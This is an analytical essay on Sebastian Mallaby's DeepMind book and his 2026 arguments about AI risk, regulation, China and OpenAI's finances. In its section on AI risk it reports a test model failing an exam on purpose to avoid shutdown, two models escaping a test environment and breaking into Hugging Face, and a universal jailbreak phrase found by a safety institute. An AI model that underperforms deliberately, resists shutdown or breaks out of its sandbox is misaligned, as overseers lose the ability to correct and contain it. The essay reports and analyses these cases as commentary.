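Most reviewers liked the book. On its page for *The Infinity Machine*, Penguin quotes John Thornhill of the Financial Times, who calls it "the most insightful portrait of Hassabis to date", and Tom Whipple of The Times, who praises its scientific scenes. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review for the Spectator, found the book engaging. Publishers choose the most favorable quotes, and one of Penguin's comes from The Economist, whose editor in chief is Mallaby's wife. The magazine usually keeps its reviewers anonymous but names them when a book's author is closely connected with it, which probably explains why Penguin can credit the review to Gideon Lichfield.

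Digitopoly's reviewer admired how Mallaby explains the technology without mathematics, but found two omissions. The book includes little about how DeepMind's discoveries reach Google's products, or why some impressive systems never make money. IBM's Watson, for example, won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 but later lost IBM billions. The book also leaves out public funding. America's National Science Foundation gave Fei-Fei Li half a million dollars in 2009, when nobody else would pay for ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures behind the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks. Both are fair criticisms of a book told through founders and executives. The reviewer's British example is weaker. He faults UK Research and Innovation for giving Hassabis nothing, but it did not exist until 2018.

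The more serious complaint is that Mallaby is too deferential. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) argues that few serious researchers expect human-level AI soon, and that Mallaby should have asked whether Hassabis believes in it or is merely selling it. The reviewer writes that such doubts "are not permitted to sully the hero's journey". The suspicion that Hassabis is merely selling the idea does not fit the facts well, because he was working towards AI long before there was money in it, and several of the field's most eminent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, take the prospect seriously.

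The blog Popular Science Books makes a narrower criticism that is easier to support. Its four-star review, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says Mallaby still slips into "fan mode", and that a reader would think AlphaFold had perfectly predicted the structure of every protein. Mallaby also said at the launch that in 2020 "all of the proteins in nature were unraveled". When DeepMind published its predictions for human proteins in 2021, it rated them as confident for only 58 percent of the amino acid positions.

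Project Mario is a good test of the charge of deference, because Mallaby published a chapter that his most important source disliked, about a defeat that neither Hassabis nor Google had any reason to publicize. He also interviewed Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder who fell out with Hassabis, and The Critic itself notes that the book includes Suleyman's dismay at how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of employees. Mallaby also says that Hassabis killed Elixir, his first company, by demanding too much of its engineers.

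The Project Mario chapter may have annoyed Hassabis, but it also flatters him by showing him trying to protect the world from corporate control and losing to a much richer company. Mallaby is less sceptical about Hassabis's character than about his decisions. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis cares about safety "genuinely, sincerely". To show that he had not simply believed what he was told, he described a children's party at which a publisher friend of his advised Hassabis to train AI systems by having them compete with each other. DeepMind had been doing this for years, but Hassabis politely said it was a very good idea. The anecdote shows that Hassabis has good manners, but it is no evidence about what he would do if safety meant Google losing its lead.

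The two men also promoted the book together, appearing on stage at an Intelligence Squared event in London where Mallaby called Hassabis "the most interesting figure in AI" (Fortune, 2026). In the book, Mallaby appears to report independently but judge Hassabis's motives generously.

### Hassabis's new job and the book's second life

Digitopoly's reviewer advised people to read the book soon, before its later parts became dated. One of those parts was already dated when the review appeared at the end of August 2026.

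Mallaby describes the recent years as a recovery. Pichai merged two laboratories that disliked each other and were eight time zones apart, Hassabis ran the combined lab, and "in two and a half years, they overtook OpenAI". Counting from April 2023, that means late 2025, when many people did think Google's Gemini was the best model. At the book's launch, only months later, Mallaby said that the best was now probably Anthropic's Claude and that the leading models were very close.

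On 5 August 2026, Google announced in Pichai and Hassabis (2026), *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting to Pichai. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch date. Jumper had left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had left for OpenAI. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 percent on the news.

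Constantin (2026) observed in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that there are two ways to understand the move. Hassabis explained it by saying that AI of human-level generality is "close at hand" and that it is critical to get the next steps right, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) stressed the delays, the departures and the pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both explanations could be true, and nobody outside Google can say how much each mattered.

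Mallaby was right that the merger let Google catch up, but the lead that followed was temporary. His explanation needs more revision. He mainly credited Hassabis's experience of running teams of game designers, but if Hassabis's leadership explains the success of 2025, it must also partly explain the delays of 2026. The 2014 "victory" also looks less impressive given Constantin's point that authority over Google's AI has moved from London to California. Google still pays for research in London, but people there have less say over what happens to it.

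The change matters most for the question of whether a great person can be good. The book leaves readers with Hassabis's promise to develop AI responsibly if he is in control, but he has now handed the daily running of the team that builds Gemini to someone else. He may have more influence over long-term strategy as Alphabet's chief scientist. Still, the change bore out Mallaby's warning that one person's good intentions were a poor safeguard, and did so sooner than he probably expected.

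Mallaby's book on DeepMind won the Financial Times and Standard Chartered Business Book of the Year Award on 4 December 2026. He had also won in 2016 for his life of Alan Greenspan, and is the only author to have won twice, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year*. Roula Khalaf, who chaired the jury and edits the Financial Times, where Mallaby was once a contributing editor, called the book a "wonderfully written and reported exploration" of Hassabis's life and work.

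## His arguments about AI risk, regulation and China

While promoting *The Infinity Machine* in 2026, Mallaby also argued for AI policies in articles, on his podcast and in interviews. He had changed his mind about the danger of AI after a conversation in Toronto, and about China after an eight-day visit there.

### The conversation with Hinton

When Mallaby began the book in 2022, he expected machines to become cleverer than people but saw no reason for them to attack. Humans evolved to fight hard to survive and pass on their DNA, but machines did not evolve, so he assumed they would lack that drive. He said on The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?* that he then visited Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, and spent two hours in Hinton's kitchen trying to talk him out of his pessimism.

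Hinton granted that machines have not evolved to survive, but he thought people would give them the drive anyway. In his example, the owner of a powerful AI fears that a Russian or Chinese AI will attack it. The owner is too slow to notice a cyberattack in time, so he lets his AI watch for attacks, defend itself and perhaps strike back, which amounts to telling it to survive. Mallaby agrees with this argument.

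Hinton's argument explains why someone would build an AI that protects itself from enemies, but it doesn't show that the AI would resist its owner. Antivirus software often blocks malware that tries to disable it, yet an administrator can still switch it off. Hinton would also need to show, for instance, that a very capable system would treat any shutdown as an attack. Mallaby isn't worried by the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips kills everyone because people use up metal. He thinks only crude programming would fail to forbid that. But a programmer could also forbid an AI to resist its owner, so Mallaby needs a reason to think that this rule would fail.

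He has some evidence. In one kind of test, researchers told a model that they would switch it off if it passed an exam, and its written reasoning showed that it failed on purpose. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models got out of their testing environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Mallaby discussed the break-in on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. The exam result is closer to Hinton's point, but the test was artificial. The break-in shows that barriers can fail in practice, though there is no sign that the models were trying to survive.

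Mallaby concludes that the probability of doom is not high but not zero. He told Ferriss that an estimate of zero, which he attributes to Meta's former chief scientist Yann LeCun, is crazy. In *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, he told Yascha Mounk that the near-certainty of Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is "ridiculously high". That leaves a very wide range, and Mallaby gives no number. He calls the question a Rorschach test. One of Hinton's former students had told him that, before Hinton expected AI to finish off humanity, he expected bioweapons to do it. Mallaby says he can see the case for being very worried himself, but "temperamentally and emotionally, I just can't get there". His view that the probability is low therefore seems to rest mostly on his temperament, though he rejects zero because of Hinton's argument.

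### Release rules

Most of Mallaby's proposals also deal with people who misuse AI, so they would make sense even if machines never turned on anyone. His starting point is the race between laboratories. He told Brunswick Review that the world is no safer if two laboratories are careful and three are not. His example is Anthropic, which barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as an enemy and said it would buy from someone else.

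That episode shows that one company cannot stop a determined buyer, but it is weaker evidence that a careful laboratory makes no difference. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could break into a very wide range of software, and gave it only to a restricted list of users. The restriction delayed criminals' access to such a model. A leading laboratory can create this kind of delay, but it cannot control what its rivals release when they catch up.

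Mythos also led the Trump administration, which had opposed regulation, to take control of who could have the model. In June the administration told Anthropic not to supply the model to foreigners, and Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. The government did not restrict a comparable OpenAI model. On the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, Mallaby called this chaotic policymaking and said a permanent regulator was the obvious alternative.

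Mallaby wants a federal agency to test the most powerful models before release and block the dangerous ones, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. He rejects the argument that software is too elusive to regulate and calls the task "perfectly simple", because companies train these models on huge clusters of chips that are easy to find. But the comparison with medicines is less straightforward, because a drug trial tests one product for a stated use in a defined group of patients, while a general-purpose model has uses that nobody has thought of yet.

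Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter, pointed out to Mallaby that a regulator would probably be too strict, because people will blame it for a disaster it failed to prevent but not for the useful things it delayed. Funding is also a problem, and Schneider put the budget of the existing American testing body at about $10 million a year. Mallaby sees the self-regulatory body that Hassabis has proposed as a way to avoid depending on Congress for funds, although the companies it judged might then be paying for it.

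Mallaby would also strengthen the national safety institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute once found a phrase that unlocked forbidden behaviour in any of the leading models and told the laboratories, which fixed the flaw. This is a good example because a public body caught something that several rich companies had missed. He is less reliable on the American institute. He told Brunswick Review that laboratories had been obliged to submit their models to it under Biden, but in June he described Biden's approach as voluntary. The later description is closer to the truth. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their own safety tests, but the institute tested models by agreement.

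His last remedy is a levy to pay for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He expects companies to spend too little on it because a company like Google has a commercial reason to keep its customers safe but much less reason to pay to prevent harm to everyone else. He suggested to Mounk that a laboratory spending $1 billion on training a model should set aside perhaps 20 percent, or $200 million, for safety research. The economic argument is standard, but the 20 percent figure is a guess. A company could also relabel ordinary product work as safety research, since customers also want models that follow instructions.

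### Open-weight models

Mallaby would ban the most powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot switch the model off when someone misuses it. He often cites a large cyberattack in Mexico, in which hackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to steal tax, health and electoral records. When the companies found out, they cut the hackers off.

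The example supports him only in part. Both models were closed, and the hackers had already stolen data before anyone stopped them. A company can use a kill switch to limit an attack only after it notices the attack.

Open-weight models are also cheap and have other benefits. Mounk gave the example of a publisher who can index a confidential manuscript on a private computer without sending the text to an AI company. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate an attack on it by OpenAI's models, so defenders need good models too. A European company that relies on Anthropic can lose its service because of a decision in Washington, as happened in June. Mallaby accepts this last point. He would let other countries have their own kill switches, provided they had a responsible safety institute to operate them.

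He would also leave small academic models alone, which would preserve many of the benefits. The case for a ban is strong for a model that can do what Mythos does. But a ban will become harder to enforce, because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper and more developers will be able to afford it.

### From backing export controls to doubting them

In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Mallaby defended them in a long essay for the Washington Post in January 2023. He hoped they would keep the best AI out of Chinese hands. He began to doubt them in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model despite the controls.

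In March 2026 his Chinese publisher took him to Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. He visited Huawei, Ant Group and Hikvision, and met Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, for two hours. People kept bringing up AI safety before he did, although friends from the Biden administration had told him that nobody in China cared about it, because the Chinese associate catastrophe with politics and technology with getting richer. When Mounk asked whether the people he met were talking about censorship, Mallaby said they meant machines acting against their users. Researchers were warning people not to install OpenClaw, a program that takes control of a computer to carry out tasks, while crowds queued outside Tencent's headquarters for help installing it. The government eventually told people not to install it.

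Mallaby told The Wire China that he had about thirty conversations and was not claiming to be the last word. He does not speak Chinese, and he mostly met academics and executives interested in his book. His translator warned him that elites were discussing safety but that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything except accelerate. The conversations are enough to disprove the claim that nobody in China cares about safety, but they cannot show what agreement the party would sign.

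### Chips in exchange for closed models

Mallaby models his plan for China on Cold War nuclear policy. Deterrence kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, but it could not keep nuclear weapons away from terrorists and smaller states. To prevent that spread, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency and then the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let countries without the bomb have nuclear power if they accepted inspections. Mallaby wants a similar agreement for AI, under which the United States and China would monitor large chip clusters and stop releasing powerful open-weight models. Other countries could adapt advanced models to their own languages and cultures if they followed the same rules.

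When people tell Mallaby that China is impossible to negotiate with, he replies that the superpowers agreed on non-proliferation just six years after Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), also called for a treaty between the United States and China.

In *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith gave several reasons to doubt the comparison. He noted that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, whereas almost any AI model has both good and bad uses. Inspectors would have to reach deep into private companies, and some countries developed the bomb regardless of the treaty. AI is also moving too fast for an agreement that takes years. Mallaby called this "massively defeatist" and answered that every AI industry outside China depends on American chips, customers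 or capital, so Washington and Beijing could enforce a deal together. That is a reasonable answer about training new models, but it does not help with a stolen model, because the thief can copy it without limit, unlike enriched uranium.

Mallaby would loosen the export controls in exchange for an agreement. But he also says the controls achieve little, which would give China little reason to make concessions for their removal. If China would concede a lot, the controls must be hurting it, and the United States would be giving up something valuable.

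The two countries may value the chips differently. Mallaby says the controls badly disrupted some of China's most important companies, which they could do without making America much safer. Schneider's figures support another explanation. He estimates that the rest of the world has ten or twelve times as much computing power as China, and training a good model takes far less of it than serving the model to millions of people. So China could be only six months behind on its best model and still want chips badly. This makes the bargain more plausible, but it also means the controls have more effect than Mallaby acknowledges.

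The terms are also awkward, because China could start releasing open-weight models again in a day, but the United States could not take back the chips. China now has more to give up, too. Its laboratories first gave their models away because nobody would pay for them, but in the summer of 2026 Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech about supplying AI to the world. Schneider noticed that Xi also wanted the technology to be safe and controllable, which leaves Xi room to change his mind.

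### The case for keeping the controls

Chris McGuire, a colleague of Mallaby's who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, defended the controls on the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. He said their designers always expected them to have more effect as models needed more computing power. He estimated that, on generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and would be seventeen times worse in two years according to Huawei's own plans. By 2027 or 2028, China might be unable to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

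Mallaby pressed McGuire on the loopholes. Smugglers bring chips into China, and Chinese companies may legally train models on American cloud services. Chinese laboratories also use distillation, which means asking a stronger model millions of questions and training their own on the answers. McGuire admitted this and said it was a reason to tighten the rules. He also opposed managing AI jointly with China. He believed Chinese leaders see arms control as something America used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

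The record so far favours Mallaby on the quality of models. His estimates of China's lag have ranged from two to eight months, and Schneider, who thought it had been eighteen months when ChatGPT came out, put it at five or six in the summer of 2026. McGuire's forecast is about what happens next, and should be testable within two years. Goldsmith also questioned whether a short lead is worthless, since six months with a model like Mythos might be enough for America to repair its own systems and break into China's. Mallaby conceded the point.

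McGuire did not oppose talks, and he agreed that powerful open-weight models needed limits. He recalled that the United States had quietly cooperated with the Russians on locks that stop a thief from arming a nuclear weapon. That kind of cooperation is more modest than what Mallaby proposed, and it doesn't require selling chips.

Mallaby was right that China would talk to the United States about AI, but there is no evidence that his articles contributed to the talks. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The commitments in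 these reports do not cover open-weight models or chip sales, so the bargain he proposed has not yet been tried.

### The "singularity delusion"

The unnamed head of a leading laboratory told Mallaby that it did not matter if the controls leaked, because by 2028 AI would be writing its own successors, progress would become extremely rapid, and whoever got there first would have won. Mallaby and a colleague, Sebastian Elbaum, called this idea the "singularity delusion" in *Foreign Affairs*.

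Mallaby told Faster, Please!'s *Week In Review #41* that the AI frontier was accelerating "really, really fast". But he doubts that a brilliant model on a laboratory's server would change the world overnight. A law firm, for example, must ask its clients before giving their files to an AI, protect the files from hackers and decide who is liable for mistakes. Using AI across an economy also takes data centres and power stations, which are slow to build.

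People who expect a takeoff reply that a sufficiently intelligent model would work out for itself how to fit into a company or an army. Mallaby thinks office politics and caution would still get in the way. McGuire, who takes a middle position, thinks self-improvement is already starting to widen the American lead but distillation will keep China from falling hopelessly behind. Mallaby allows one exception to his view, that a government could use a vastly superior model to plant hidden access throughout a rival's networks before the rival caught up.

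This argument holds for productivity but is weak on danger, because a model can be dangerous without being widely used, as OpenAI's models were when they broke into Hugging Face. The argument also weakens his case against the export controls. If the country that uses AI most widely wins, the number of chips matters more than who has the best model, and China lacks chips.

### OpenAI's money

In a New York Times article published on 13 January 2026, *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, Mallaby argued that OpenAI could run out of money "over the next 18 months", as Futurism quoted him. He expected Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company to absorb it. He also argued that AI's promise was real, and according to Newser's *OpenAI May Be Doomed, but Not the AI Business* (2026), he cited studies in which companies were already earning meaningful returns on AI. He later told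 a Council on Foreign Relations audience that there was an OpenAI bubble but no AI bubble.

He reasons that the leading models are similar, so customers will switch if one company raises its prices. Google can cover its losses with money from its other businesses, but OpenAI has to keep finding investors. Leaked documents suggested that it needed $660 billion by 2030. It announced a $120 billion fundraising in the spring of 2026, but much of that was conditional or came as computing power instead of cash. Even counting the full amount, OpenAI would need more than five rounds of that size. Mallaby, who advises two venture firms, blames investors who gave founders extra votes and asked for little oversight in return.

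OpenAI's finances gave him good reason to worry. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren*, cited reports that its annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025 and that it had lost more than $11.5 billion in a single quarter, a rate of more than $46 billion a year. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, but Fortune ran a headline in December describing its revenue growth as reportedly stagnating.

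Mallaby himself has given the best argument on the other side. He told Ferriss that users will find it hard to leave an AI system once it holds a lot of information about them, along with their credit card details, and that companies can then charge more. If that happens soon enough, revenue from OpenAI's enormous user base could cover its losses.

The eighteen months run until July 2027, so the forecast has not failed. But in July 2026, on Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, he again saw a real chance that OpenAI would run out of money within eighteen months, which moved the deadline to early 2028. OpenAI may go public before then. *What Happens If OpenAI Dies*, a critical post on the blog Where's Your Ed At, mentions a New York Times report from June that the company was leaning towards a listing in 2027.

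Anthropic, which Mallaby had called well managed and safe from a bubble, went public in November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, the most ever, according to the Associated Press. Investors still have a lot of money for AI laboratories, but OpenAI would need eight times what Anthropic raised. If OpenAI couldn't raise that much, the damage would probably spread, because it has promised to pay for much of the data-centre construction that Mallaby said in June accounted for at least half of American economic growth.
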